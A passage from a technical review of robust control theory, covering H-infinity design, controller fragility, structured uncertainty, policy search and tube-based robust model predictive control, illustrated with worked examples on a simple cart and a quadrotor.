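- The largest eigenvalue of XY is below γ².

The conditions can be applied to a cart that moves continuously, with dynamics ẋ = u + w₁, sensor reading y = x + w₂ and, again, output (x, u). Both equations reduce to 1 = (1 − 1/γ²)X², so X and Y both equal 1/√(1 − 1/γ²) for any γ above 1. Their product is γ²/(γ² − 1), which is below γ² only if γ is above √2. With exact measurements, every γ above 1 would be achievable, so sensor noise raises the limit from 1 to about 1.41. The LQG controller for the same plant has a peak gain of 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

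Like an LQG controller, the H-infinity controller combines an estimator with a feedback rule. But its estimator assumes that the worst disturbance γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx is acting, and its correction gain contains an extra factor (I − γ⁻²YX)⁻¹. In the example with γ = 1.5, this factor is 5, and the gain on the difference between the measured and predicted y is 6.7, compared with 1 in the LQG design. The estimator therefore relies less on the model. Doyle's fictitious noise had the same effect on the Kalman filter. As γ grows without limit, the controller becomes the LQG controller.

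### Matrix inequalities and weights

In the 1990s, engineers replaced the Riccati equations with linear matrix inequalities. Such an inequality requires a matrix to be positive or negative semidefinite, where the matrix's entries depend linearly on the unknowns. Its solutions form a convex set, so a numerical solver can find the best one without getting stuck at a local optimum. According to Apkarian and Noll, a 1994 paper by Gahinet and Apkarian first reduced H-infinity control to linear matrix inequalities.

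A discrete-time version in Wang and Tang (2026), *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, is easy to apply to the cart. The rule u = −kx has a gain of at most γ exactly when some positive P makes the matrix

[ (1 − k)²P − P + 1 + k²  (1 − k)P ]
[ (1 − k)P  P − γ² ]

negative semidefinite. For k = 1, the off-diagonal entries vanish and the condition is 2 ≤ P ≤ γ², which again gives √2. If k is unknown too, the matrix contains products of unknowns and the inequality is no longer linear. Wang and Tang restore linearity with a larger matrix and new unknowns, which for the cart are γ/P and −kγ/P.

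All these methods minimise whatever norm the designer specifies, and the unweighted norm is seldom the right one. A real loop cannot react to very fast disturbances, so they pass through with a factor of about 1, and no controller can bring the peak below that. Zames therefore had to introduce weighting functions in 1981, which are filters that make some frequencies count more than others. Apkarian and Noll, for example, describe a low-pass filter on the tracking error, because the plant only needs to follow slow commands, and a high-pass filter on the input, because rapid movements wear out actuators. *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization* (Kwakernaak, 1993) builds robust design around a weighted problem of this kind, known as mixed sensitivity.

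Weights can also describe the model error. If W(iω) bounds the error at each frequency, the loop is stable for all such errors when |W(iω)T(iω)| is below 1 at every frequency. A designer can then allow for large errors at high frequencies, where models tend to be poor, without giving up performance at low ones. Choosing weights takes judgement, and their effects are not always obvious. On the cart, if u² counts r times as much as x², the smallest gain is √(1 + r), but the best rule is u = −x for every r, and only a filter that depends on frequency can change that rule.

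### Limits that the norm does not enforce

A bound on energy does not keep the cart's position within a set limit. If w is 1 for 100 steps, its energy is 100, and a gain of √2 guarantees only that the total of x² + u² is at most 200. That alone would allow the cart to be 14 units from the mark at one step. Under u = −x the cart never gets more than 1 unit away, but this follows from solving x⁺ = w, not from the norm. Apkarian and Noll list peak gain, which bounds a signal's largest value, as a separate criterion. A designer can lower the weight on x or u and check the result in simulation, but the H-infinity problem itself contains no hard limits.

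The proofs also assume that the actuator delivers whatever input the controller commands. The weak motor in the earlier example can move the cart by at most 0.5 per step. With that motor and u = −x, the same 100-step disturbance pushes the cart to 50.5, and the output is 29 times as large as the disturbance. The ratio grows without limit as the disturbance gets longer, so the linear guarantee of a finite gain no longer holds once the actuator saturates.

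The guarantee does not cover model errors outside the assumed set. An error with a gain above 1/γ may be harmless, as when the motor is 1.9 times as strong as in the model, or it may make the loop unstable, as when the motor is just over twice as strong.

### Are the controllers fragile?

The proofs usually assume that the errors are in the plant and that the controller is exactly as designed. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, gave examples of optimal and robust controllers, including H-infinity designs, whose loops became unstable after vanishingly small changes to the controller's coefficients. These loops usually also had extremely poor gain and phase margins.

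One of their examples was a controller for an electromagnetic suspension, which by their measure tolerated coefficient changes of only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent. Their measure treats the coefficients as one vector and compares the smallest destabilising change with the length of that vector. The coefficients range from about 1,500 to almost 10¹⁸, so the destabilising change, an 80% reduction of the smallest coefficient, is tiny relative to the length of the vector. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, recalculated the tolerance with all coefficients allowed to vary by the same percentage and found it to be 6.58%.

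Another example remained fragile after the correction, which raised its tolerance only from 0.00002% to 0.0377%. The plant, (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2), is difficult for any controller because it is unstable and at first responds in the wrong direction. The design had optimised only the upper gain margin, which does not measure tolerance to other changes in the loop. Moreira and Basilio therefore blame the choice of criterion and weights, not H-infinity optimisation itself. Among the other replies they survey, Mäkilä points out that realistic designs have several objectives, and Whidborne and colleagues choose a form of the controller that makes the closed loop less sensitive to errors in the coefficients.

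These replies answer the claim that H-infinity controllers are fragile in general, but designers still need to test separately for errors in the controller's coefficients or include those errors in the model, because optimising a criterion may worsen anything the designer left out of it.

### Errors and controllers with a structure

The designer often knows more about the model error than a bound on its gain, for example that it consists of separate errors in two components. Suppose that w₁ = δ₁z₁ and w₂ = δ₂z₂, while the controlled system gives z₁ = 10w₂ and z₂ = 0.1w₁. A signal that goes once around this loop is multiplied by δ₁δ₂, so the loop is stable whenever both errors have gain below 1. However, the norm from w to z is 10, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors with gain below 0.1. The bound is this low because the theorem also covers an error leading from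 z₁ to w₂, which could sustain a signal with a gain of only 0.1, even though the two components cannot produce such an error.

The structured singular value, μ, removes this source of conservatism. It is the inverse of the size of the smallest error with the stated structure that brings the loop to the edge of instability. In the example, μ is 1, which can be found by measuring w₁ and z₁ in units ten times as large. This leaves δ₁ unchanged and reduces the norm to 1. In general, computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Engineers therefore look for the units that give the smallest norm and use that norm as an upper bound on μ. Doyle and Packard's *Review of LFTs, LMIs, and μ* explains the role of linear matrix inequalities in such problems.

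Requiring the controller to have a simple structure creates another difficulty. The controllers from the Riccati equations have as many states as the plant and all the weighting filters combined. Apkarian and Noll argue that this is why the methods of the 1980s failed to take hold in practice, where engineers prefer PID controllers, alone or combined with filters. If the structure is fixed in advance, the problem is no longer convex, and the norm is not smooth in the controller's parameters. Even deciding whether a stabilising controller exists is NP-complete for several common structures, including controllers with fewer states than the plant.

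The title of their article refers to a method from 2006 that searches for a local optimum directly in the controller's parameters. This involves far fewer unknowns than using matrix inequalities. In one power-grid problem with 90 states, the controller had 81 parameters, and matrix inequalities would have added 12,285 unknowns. Airbus used software based on this method to redesign the attitude controllers of the Rosetta space probe. "Solved" is a generous description, because the method may miss the best controller or fail to find any. Any controller it does find still has a complete guarantee, because the eigenvalue test can check its norm.

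*Data-Driven Structured Control for Continuous-Time LTI Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes structured controllers from measured data instead of a model. The algorithm often finds a satisfactory controller, but the paper doesn't guarantee convergence, because a stabilising controller with the required structure may not exist, and checking whether one does is NP-hard.

### Finding the controller by policy search

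Reinforcement learning often adjusts a policy's parameters step by step based on the measured cost. Applying this method to H-infinity control is the closest link between the two fields so far, but it is difficult because the gain can have a kink at its minimum. For the cart, the slope of γ(k) jumps from −0.71 just below the minimum at k = 1 to 2.12 just above it. An algorithm that stops only when the slope is small therefore never stops, and one with fixed steps jumps back and forth across the minimum. For larger plants, the gain is also not convex in the controller's parameters.

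*Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (2022) reports that every Clarke stationary point in these landscapes is a global minimum if the controller measures the whole state. For the cart, a Clarke stationary point is a value of k where the slope is zero or where zero lies between the slopes on either side. A search therefore cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. However, the survey noted that the amount of data such a search needs was still unknown.

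Wang and Tang bound the number of evaluations needed by a search that uses only values of the gain, not its slopes. With high probability, the search comes within ε of the best gain after a number of evaluations that grows roughly as n/ε³, where n is the number of entries in the feedback matrix. All intermediate controllers also stabilise the plant with high probability. Earlier work either gave no rate for the gap to the best gain or assumed that the search stays among stabilising controllers.

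Controllers that work from noisy measurements have internal states, and different internal descriptions can represent the same controller. Zheng, Pai and Tang (2023), in *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I*, study the resulting landscapes for LQG and H-infinity control and show that here too, stationary points are globally optimal if they satisfy a nondegeneracy condition. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, show that a nearly stationary controller is nearly optimal within a suitable bounded set. They do not show that a particular algorithm stays in this set, and their convergence rate needs a further assumption about how abruptly the landscape's slopes change. They leave controllers with a fixed structure to future work.

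Policy search is slow compared with design from a known model. Soleymani and Jaillet also describe a model-based method that repeatedly halves an interval for γ, so each additional decimal place takes three or four more tests, whereas in Wang and Tang's bound for policy search it takes about a thousand times as many evaluations. Wang and Tang's search must also start from a controller that already stabilises the plant, and it needs the exact H-infinity norm of every controller it tries. On a real plant, a learner would have to estimate that norm from experiments, even though it depends on the worst disturbance, which may not occur in those experiments.

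## Proofs for robust model predictive control: constraints kept under every bounded disturbance

The H-infinity norm limits the energy of the cart's motion but does not keep the cart on its track. In robust MPC, the designer specifies a set W containing every possible disturbance, and the controller makes only plans that respect the cart's limits for all of them. Ordinary MPC sometimes tolerates small disturbances by luck, but in *Robust Model Predictive Control*, a lecture built around the cart's equation, Raković (2016) advises engineers to "ensure robustness by design rather than hoping to get it for free".

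### Games against nature

Designing for the worst disturbance is an older idea than MPC. Rawlings and Mannini (2025), in *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*, trace it to work by Bulgakov in the 1940s. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems*, studied a linear plant with a bounded input and a bounded disturbance. He looked for the control law with the best guaranteed performance, meaning the lowest worst-case cost over all allowed disturbances.

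Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, required the state to stay inside a given set at every step. They treated nature as an opponent who chooses each disturbance after seeing the input, and they solved the game backwards. Suppose the next state must lie in a set S. Before the disturbance acts, the input must then bring the state into the smaller set

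E = { y : y + w ∈ S for every w in W }

The present state is safe if it meets its own limits and some allowed input leads from it into E. Repeating the calculation gives a safe set for each earlier step. The controller can keep the state within its limits if it starts inside these sets; otherwise, disturbances can force a violation.

Most of this section uses the cart x⁺ = x + u + w on a track that extends 1 unit to either side of the mark. The motor moves the cart by at most 0.5 per step, and the disturbance moves it by at most 0.1. The set E then runs from −0.9 to 0.9, and the motor can bring the cart into E from anywhere within 1.4 of the mark. That range includes the whole track, so every position on the track is safe for any number of steps.

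The same is true for disturbances of up to 0.5. If w can reach 0.6, the safe interval shrinks by 0.1 on each side with every further step. No safe position is left with six steps to go, so no controller can guarantee that the cart stays on the track that long.

For plants with many states, these sets are hard to compute exactly. Bertsekas and Rhodes approximated them by ellipsoids, which led to linear control laws. Bertsekas's follow-up, *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, covers the infinite-horizon case, in which the safe set becomes a robust invariant set.

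MPC began in industry in the late 1970s, when engineers at refineries and chemical plants started choosing inputs by optimising a predicted response, because this let them account for limits on valves and temperatures. *Feasible Model Predictive Control with Bounded Disturbances* (Hovd, 2006) calls the method a remarkable industrial success. The early schemes planned with a nominal model. Min-max MPC later combined them with the older game. At every step, it searches for the plan with the lowest worst-case cost among those that satisfy the limits under every disturbance.

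Rawlings and Mannini distinguish two kinds of bound on the disturbance w, which separate robust MPC from H-infinity control. If the bound applies to the total energy of w and there are no hard limits, the min-max problem leads to the H-infinity controller for a plant that starts at rest. Robust MPC usually bounds w at each step instead, so the disturbance can continue forever and its total energy can be unlimited.

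### Fixed inputs or feedback laws

The simplest min-max plan is a list of fixed inputs. As in the earlier open-loop example, the range of possible positions widens with every step, here by 0.2, and fills the whole track after ten steps. No list of eleven fixed inputs can therefore guarantee that the cart stays on the track, even if it starts at the mark, although a controller that measures x can easily hold it there. For an unstable plant, the range of possible states grows exponentially.

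Replanning at every step does not solve this, because each plan still ignores the controller's later corrections. To account for them, the plan would have to consist of feedback laws, which assign an input to every possible state. The optimisation would then have to search over functions instead of numbers.

For a linear plant with convex limits, we need only consider disturbances at the corners of W and choose an input for each history of such disturbances. The cart has two corners, so N steps give 2ᴺ histories. A plant with two state variables and four corners has about 4.4 trillion histories after 21 steps. Dynamic programming avoids this growth with the horizon, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) describes finding the optimal policy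 as NP-hard even with only an additive disturbance.

Witsenhausen had pointed out another difficulty, in a passage that Rawlings and Mannini quote: "a global minimax need not be a local minimax". An algorithm that compares a solution only with its neighbours can therefore miss the solution with the best worst case.

### Building the tube

Tube methods avoid most of this work by fixing the form of the feedback before planning. *Robust model predictive control using tubes* (Langson, Chryssochoos and colleagues, 2004) uses time-varying feedback that is linear plus an offset in each of several regions. The computation needed for planning grows only linearly with the horizon. *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) gives the simpler version that most later work builds on.

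Write the plant as x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w. The controller makes a nominal plan with state z and input v, which follows z⁺ = Az + Bv without any disturbance. To the plant it applies

u = v + K(x − z)

where K is a fixed gain that pulls the true state towards the plan. Subtracting the two equations gives the error e = x − z:

e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w

Neither z nor v appears here, so the designer can study the error once, before the controller runs, and the result holds for every plan. This step uses the linearity of the plant.

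Next, the designer finds a robust invariant set R for the error, meaning that an error that starts in R stays in R for every w in W. For the cart with K = −0.5, the error follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w, and the smallest such set is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The tube is the sequence of sets z₀ + R, z₁ + R, and so on.

The plan must leave room for the error, so the designer tightens the limits. Let X be the set of allowed states and U the set of allowed inputs. The plan may use only those z for which z + e is in X for every e in R. This smaller set is written X ⊖ R. The correction Ke also uses part of the input range, so v must lie in U ⊖ KR. On the cart, |z| can be at most 0.8. The correction uses up to 0.1 of the motor's range, which leaves |v| at most 0.4.

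Finally, the plan must end in a terminal set, which is a set of nominal states where a known rule can keep z forever without breaking the tightened limits. For the cart, this set can be just the mark at 0, because the nominal plan can stay there with v = 0.

At each step the controller measures x and solves the following problem. It chooses z₀ and v₀, …, vₙ₋₁ to minimise a quadratic cost, where n is the horizon, under these conditions:

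- x − z₀ is in R.
- The plan follows the nominal model.
- Every z is in X ⊖ R and every v is in U ⊖ KR.
- zₙ is in the terminal set.

If the sets have flat faces, this is a quadratic programme, the same kind of problem that ordinary linear MPC solves. The disturbance does not appear in it. The main addition, which Mayne, Seron and Raković introduced, is that z₀ is a free variable that must be close to the measured state but need not equal it.

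### Why a plan always exists

Suppose the problem has a solution at the current state x. Then x = z₀ + e with z₀ in X ⊖ R and e in R, so x is in X by the definition of ⊖. The same argument with U and KR shows that the input is in U. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves this part in one line, even though its plant is nonlinear, because the only difficulty is finding a valid R.

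The harder part is to show that the problem also has a solution at the next state. Without disturbances, the next state would be z₁ and the controller could continue the old plan. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025), a tutorial on mobile robots, points out that a disturbance prevents this because the plant does not arrive at the planned state. In the tube method, the error equation gives x⁺ = z₁ + e⁺ with e⁺ in R, so z₁ is an allowed starting point for a new plan even though the plant did not reach it exactly.

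As in the proof for ordinary MPC, the controller can shift the old plan by one step and let the terminal rule supply the end:

z₁, z₂, …, zₙ, and then the state to which the terminal rule leads from zₙ

The states up to zₙ meet the tightened limits because they belonged to the old plan. The added step starts at zₙ, which is in the terminal set, so it also meets these limits and ends in that set again. So the problem has a solution at x⁺ whatever the disturbance was. By induction, if it has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, which is called recursive feasibility. Each solution keeps x and u within their limits, so the limits always hold.

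Here too, the controller does not need the best plan. If it runs out of computing time, it can use the shifted one.

For stability, the designer also needs a terminal cost that falls along the terminal rule by at least the cost of each step. If V(x) is the cost of the best plan and ℓ(z₀, v₀) is the cost of its first step, the shifted plan then gives

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(z₀, v₀)

This inequality lacks the disturbance term that appeared in the one for ordinary MPC, because V depends on the plan and the tube already accounts for the disturbance. V is zero everywhere in R, since when x is in R the controller can choose z₀ = 0 and plan to stay at 0. It follows that z₀ converges to 0 exponentially and x converges to R.

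The theorem does not guarantee convergence to a point. If w stays at 0.1, the cart comes to rest at 0.2, and if w keeps changing, the cart keeps moving within R. No controller could hold the cart still at the mark against a disturbance it cannot predict. Mayne, Seron and Raković therefore treat R as the "origin" of the uncertain system.

### The cart, step by step

Suppose the cart starts at x = 1, the end of the track. The plan must start within 0.2 of the cart and within 0.8 of the mark, so z₀ = 0.8 is the only choice. With |v| at most 0.4, two steps of −0.4 bring the plan to 0. The table shows this plan and the cart's position under constant disturbances if the controller follows the plan to its end.

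| Step | Plan | Tube | Cart if w = 0.1 | Cart if w = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The first input is −0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.5, which is the motor's limit. When w is 0.1, the cart moves along the upper edge of the tube without crossing it.

An MPC controller would plan again after the first step. If each step costs z² + v² and the plan must end at 0 after two steps, V is 1.12 at the start. The shifted plan costs 0.32, so the proof guarantees that V is at most 0.32 after one step. The actual value is at most 0.27, because the controller finds a plan with a lower cost than the shifted one.

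The tightened limits shrink as the disturbance bound grows. If |w| is at most b, R extends 2b on either side of zero, and the plan must keep |z| at most 1 − 2b and |v| at most 0.5 − b. For b = 0.3, the limits are 0.4 for the position and 0.2 for the input. At b = 0.5, both are zero, so the only possible plan is to stay at the mark. The controller then becomes u = −0.5x, which still keeps the cart on the track. For any larger b, the planning problem has no solution.

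The exact game also reached its limit at 0.5, so with a suitable gain the tube covers every disturbance bound that any controller could handle for this cart. With K = −0.3, R would fill the track at b = 0.3, although a better controller can keep the cart safe up to 0.5. With K = −1, R is only as wide as the disturbance set, and the correction uses no more of the motor's range than with K = −0.5. Choosing K = −0.5 would therefore give up some of the track for no benefit, at least if the sensor is exact.

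### A plant with position and velocity

Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, choose the error feedback by optimisation. The feedback must cancel each disturbance completely within k steps while leaving as much room as possible within the state and input limits. The designer solves this problem once, before the controller runs. For the cart, the solution is K = −1, which cancels each disturbance in one step.

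Their numerical example is a double integrator, in which the input changes the velocity x₂ and the velocity changes the position x₁:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂ + u + w₁

x₂⁺ = x₂ + u + w₂

Each disturbance is at most 0.5 in size. The position must not exceed 1.85, the velocity must not exceed 2, and the input must stay between −2.4 and 2.4. The horizon is 21 steps, and the feedback has k = 5 steps to cancel a disturbance.

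The feedback matrices that Raković and Mayne report let us calculate how much room the tube takes. R extends 0.925 in position and 1.0 in velocity, exactly half of each limit, so the plan must keep the position below 0.925 and the velocity below 1.0. The corrections use up to 0.88 of the input limit of 2.4, which leaves about 1.52 for the plan.

The linear rule u = −x₁ − x₂ cancels each disturbance in two steps. Its tube is narrower in position, at 0.5, and equally wide in velocity. But its corrections can reach 1.5, which leaves only 0.9 of the input for planning. The optimised feedback spreads its response over more steps and leaves more input for planning.

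In the simulation, the plant starts at position 0.5 with a velocity of −8.5, far from the origin but within the limits, which are one-sided for position and velocity. Under random disturbances, the state stays in the tube, and the tube converges to R. One random run adds little to a proof, since random disturbances are rarely the worst ones. The calculation of R is more informative because it shows that, with the same feedback, disturbances twice as large would leave no room within the state limits.

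### Feedback on past disturbances

A designer can also let the controller optimise the feedback along with the plan. Goulart and Kerrigan (2005), in *Relationships Between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints*, use the cart's equation to show why this is difficult to do directly. In their example the cart starts at the mark, |w| is at most 1, |u| is at most 3 and the horizon is three steps. Let u₀ = 0, u₁ = L₁x₁ and u₂ = L₂x₂. Since x₁ = w₀ and x₂ = (1 + L₁)w₀ + w₁, the input limits hold for every disturbance exactly when

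|L₁| ≤ 3 and |L₂(1 + L₁)| + |L₂| ≤ 3

The gains L₁ = −1, L₂ = 3 satisfy both conditions, and so do L₁ = 3, L₂ = 0.6. Their average, L₁ = 1, L₂ = 1.8, does not, because the second sum is then 5.4. The allowed gains therefore do not form a convex set, so a solver that moves through them in small steps can get stuck.

The difficulty disappears if the inputs depend on past disturbances instead of states. Let u₁ = M₁w₀ and u₂ = M₂w₀ + M₃w₁. The conditions become

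|M₁| ≤ 3 and |M₂| + |M₃| ≤ 3

which describe a convex set. In these terms the two rules above are (−1, 0, 3) and (3, 2.4, 0.6), and their average, (1, 1.2, 1.8), just meets the limits. The controller can apply such a rule because it can calculate each past disturbance from measured positions, as w = x⁺ − x − u.

The averaged rule is also a state feedback, u₂ = 1.8x₂ − 2.4x₁, but it uses an earlier state as well as the current one. Goulart and Kerrigan prove that every affine feedback on present and past states has an equivalent feedback on past disturbances, and vice versa. If W has flat faces, a single linear programme of manageable size finds an allowed policy.

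Disturbance feedback gains flexibility by adding unknowns. It has 210 unknown matrices over a horizon of 21 steps, while a tube with fixed feedback has none. A good policy over a finite horizon also doesn't guarantee stability when the controller repeatedly replans. Wang, Ong and Sim (2007), in *Constrained linear system with disturbance*, proved closed-loop stability for a related form of disturbance feedback that works from the same set of starting states as time-varying state feedback.

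### Tubes that change size and shape

The tube with a fixed R is rigid. It has its full width from the first step, although the controller has just measured the state and could start with an error of zero. If the cart's plan starts at the measured position, the largest possible error s follows

s⁺ = 0.5s + 0.1

and grows from 0 to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 towards 0.2. From x = 1, the plan can then use the whole motor range of 0.5 in its first step.

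Homothetic tubes let the planner scale a fixed shape up or down at each step. Raković, Kouvaritakis and colleagues, in *Simple Homothetic Tube Model Predictive Control*, combined them with a more flexible terminal set. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) notes that the rigid tube is the special case in which the scale is always 1. Its controller learns a smaller disturbance set from data, but starts from a known outer bound.

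Elastic tubes go further and move each face of the set separately. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* (Villanueva, Müller and Houska, 2022) also moves the faces separately, but only in ways that preserve which faces meet at each corner. The corners are then linear functions of the face positions, and the planner can choose a separate input for each corner. For a state between the corners, a weighted average of these inputs works because the plant is linear.

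Villanueva and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, their method is less conservative than rigid and homothetic tubes. They prove only that it is less conservative than elastic tubes and disturbance feedback for some plants, so there is no general ranking.

The number of corners is the main obstacle. A box in twelve dimensions, one for each state of a drone, has 24 faces but 4,096 corners. *Zonotope-Based Elastic Tube Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes corner-based methods as impractical for larger plants and uses zonotopes, which are sums of line segments and can be described compactly. *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection* (2025) instead reduces the number of unknowns. With the fewest unknowns, its scheme resembles a homothetic tube.

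The tube can also shrink while the controller runs and learns more about the plant. This could break the proof, because the shifted plan was made for the old tube. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) keeps each new tube inside the previous one, so the old plan still fits. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) updates its estimate of the model and recalculates the feedback gain and the shape of the tube.

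### Model errors that depend on the plan

In the earlier example, the cart's motor has between 0.5 and 1.5 times its nominal strength. Because |u| is at most 0.5, this uncertainty adds an error of at most 0.25 to the disturbance of 0.1. A rigid tube for the total of 0.35 extends 0.7 on either side and leaves the plan only 0.3 of the track and 0.15 of the motor's range.

This is more cautious than necessary, since the error shrinks along with the input. The input is v − 0.5e, so its size is at most |v| + 0.5s, and the bound on the error follows

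s⁺ = 0.75s + 0.5|v| + 0.1

When the plan comes to rest, s approaches 0.4 instead of 0.7. The planner can include this equation as a constraint, so that it avoids large movements where they would make the tube too wide. Bujarbaruah and colleagues use a similar idea for linear plants with errors in A and B. They bound the effect of these errors in advance, and how much they tighten the limits depends on the plan.

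Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, extend this to nonlinear plants. There, subtracting the plan from the plant no longer removes z and v from the error equation. They assume instead that some feedback brings the plant closer to the plan by at least a fixed factor ρ per step when there is no disturbance. The tube size is a single number that follows

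s⁺ = ρs + (bound on the model error near the planned state and input)

and the planner tightens each limit in proportion to s. The designer does not need an explicit formula for the feedback, only a few constants that describe how well it works. But the proof needs the error bound to be consistent: the bound for a small region must not exceed the bound for a larger region that contains it. Otherwise, a new measurement could make the predicted tube wider than before, and the shifted plan might no longer fit.

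Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025), in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, optimise the feedback as well. Their controller approximates the plant by a linear model around the planned trajectory. If the true state and input stay within a distance τ of the plan, the error of this approximation is at most

μτ² + (size of the disturbance)

where μ measures how strongly the dynamics curve. For μ = 0.5 and a disturbance of 0.1, the bound is 0.12 at τ = 0.2 but 0.6 at τ = 1. The controller chooses the plan, the feedback and τ together, so that the tube really does stay within the distance τ for which the error bound holds.

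Earlier methods of this kind generally lacked a proof of recursive feasibility, because the linear model changes whenever the plan changes. Leeman and colleagues let the nonlinear trajectory start at a state other than the measured one and add a second, linear trajectory that makes up the difference. After a disturbance, the controller can keep the old nonlinear trajectory and its linear model, so the shifted plan remains valid. They prove that the constraints hold at all times and that the closed loop is input-to-state stable. The theorem still requires a terminal set that is robustly invariant for the nonlinear errors near the target.

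Other recent extensions keep the same form of proof. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) applies tubes with movable faces to nonlinear models that are differences of convex functions. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026) uses ellipsoids for nonlinear plants and proves that all limits hold if the first planning problem has a solution.

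### Which step fails without each assumption

The first step of the proof depends on the disturbance bound. If w leaves W, the error can leave R, and the proof no longer guarantees that the system stays within its limits or that the next plan is feasible. The loop may not fail immediately. If w is 0.15 at every step instead of the assumed 0.1, the cart with the two-step planner settles at 0.275, outside R but well within the track, because the controller can move the start of its plan. The proof doesn't cover this behavior, so it has to be worked out separately, and a plant that operates closer to its limits may not have that much room.

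The error equation also fails if the real plant has a delay or a flexible frame that the model lacks. The next error then depends on more than the present error and w, so R may not be invariant. In *Tube-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems with unstructured uncertainty*, Falugi and Mayne treat such unmodelled dynamics as an additional bounded disturbance. For example, suppose the unknown part of the cart never produces a force larger than δ times the cart's greatest distance from the mark so far. As long as the cart stays within 1 of the mark, this force is at most δ. The controller must therefore keep the cart within that distance for the bound to hold, and the designer still has to know δ.

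With a noisy sensor, the controller cannot check whether x − z₀ is in R. If the cart's sensor can be wrong by 0.05 and the controller follows one plan throughout, the wrong reading adds at most 0.025 to the error at each step. R then grows from 0.2 to 0.25 on either side, and the plan must leave room for the increase. In 1971 Bertsekas and Rhodes gave a necessary and sufficient condition for safety when the controller measures the state, but only sufficient conditions when the measurements are noisy. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) addresses noisy measurements with tubes that the controller updates.

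The last step of the shifted plan requires the terminal set. Without it, a plan might end with the plant moving too fast to stop before a limit just beyond the horizon. *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (2026) proves recursive feasibility only after adding a robust invariant terminal set. The paper's random simulations ran without this condition, so they do not test the controller that the theorem covers.

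Actuator limits need similar care when the plan uses a different variable from the real input. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) proves an upper bound on the input that the controller requests. If this bound exceeds what the actuator can deliver, the designer has to check separately that the actuator never saturates.

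Finally, the induction needs a first plan, so the theorem in the same paper applies only if the planning problem has a solution when the controller takes over. A cart that must reach the mark in two planned steps can start anywhere on the track, but with only one planned step it must start within 0.6 of the mark. Hovd shows how to calculate these starting regions for linear plants and how they depend on the horizon and the disturbance bound. If the plant starts outside the region, recursive feasibility gives no guarantee, and the designer needs another way to bring it inside safely.

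## Simulations and laboratory tests: the cost of the guarantees, and learned models

A proof for robust MPC covers every disturbance within the assumed bound, but it does not establish how much of the plant's operating range the tube will take up or whether the computer can finish each plan in time. Simulations can measure both for a particular plant. They are weaker evidence about safety than a proof, because a controller without any guarantee can also run without violations if the disturbances happen to be mild. If a controller with a guarantee violates a constraint and the proof is correct, at least one of the proof's assumptions was false in that run.

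### How much room a tube takes

The cart with the uncertain motor is a benchmark small enough to solve by hand. As before, the motor has between 0.5 and 1.5 times its nominal strength, and the disturbance is at most 0.1. The table shows how far each tube extends on either side of the mark when the plan is to stay there, for the earlier feedback gain K = −0.5 and for K = −1.

| | Rigid tube | Flexible tube |
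|---|---|---|
| K = −0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| K = −1 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

No controller can guarantee to keep the cart less than 0.2 from the mark. At the edge of the interval, the controller must apply an input of at least 0.2 towards the mark, because the weakest motor delivers only half the input and the disturbance can push back by 0.1. With the strongest motor, the same input moves the cart by 0.3 and the disturbance can add 0.1, so the interval must be at least 0.4 wide.

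For this cart, the better gain halves the size of the rigid tube, a slightly larger reduction than the flexible tube achieves with the poorer gain. It also adds no computing time while the controller runs. The comparison is seldom this clear for larger plants, because the best gain depends on which limits matter.

### A quadrotor near a wall

Köhler and colleagues simulated their nonlinear tube scheme on a quadrotor model with ten states and three inputs. The quadrotor must fly to a point one metre from a wall without tilting by more than 45 degrees. Gusts add drift of up to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres per second in the three directions, but the three drifts cannot all reach their maximum at once. The controller plans 3 seconds ahead in ten steps.

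The designers fix the feedback and the shape of the tube in advance, so only its size s changes along the plan. From their constants, it follows

s⁺ = 0.944s + 0.048

in units where a tube of size 1 around the target would touch the limits. After ten steps s is about 0.37, so the end of the plan gives up more than a third of the room around the target. For longer horizons s levels off at 0.86, which still fits.

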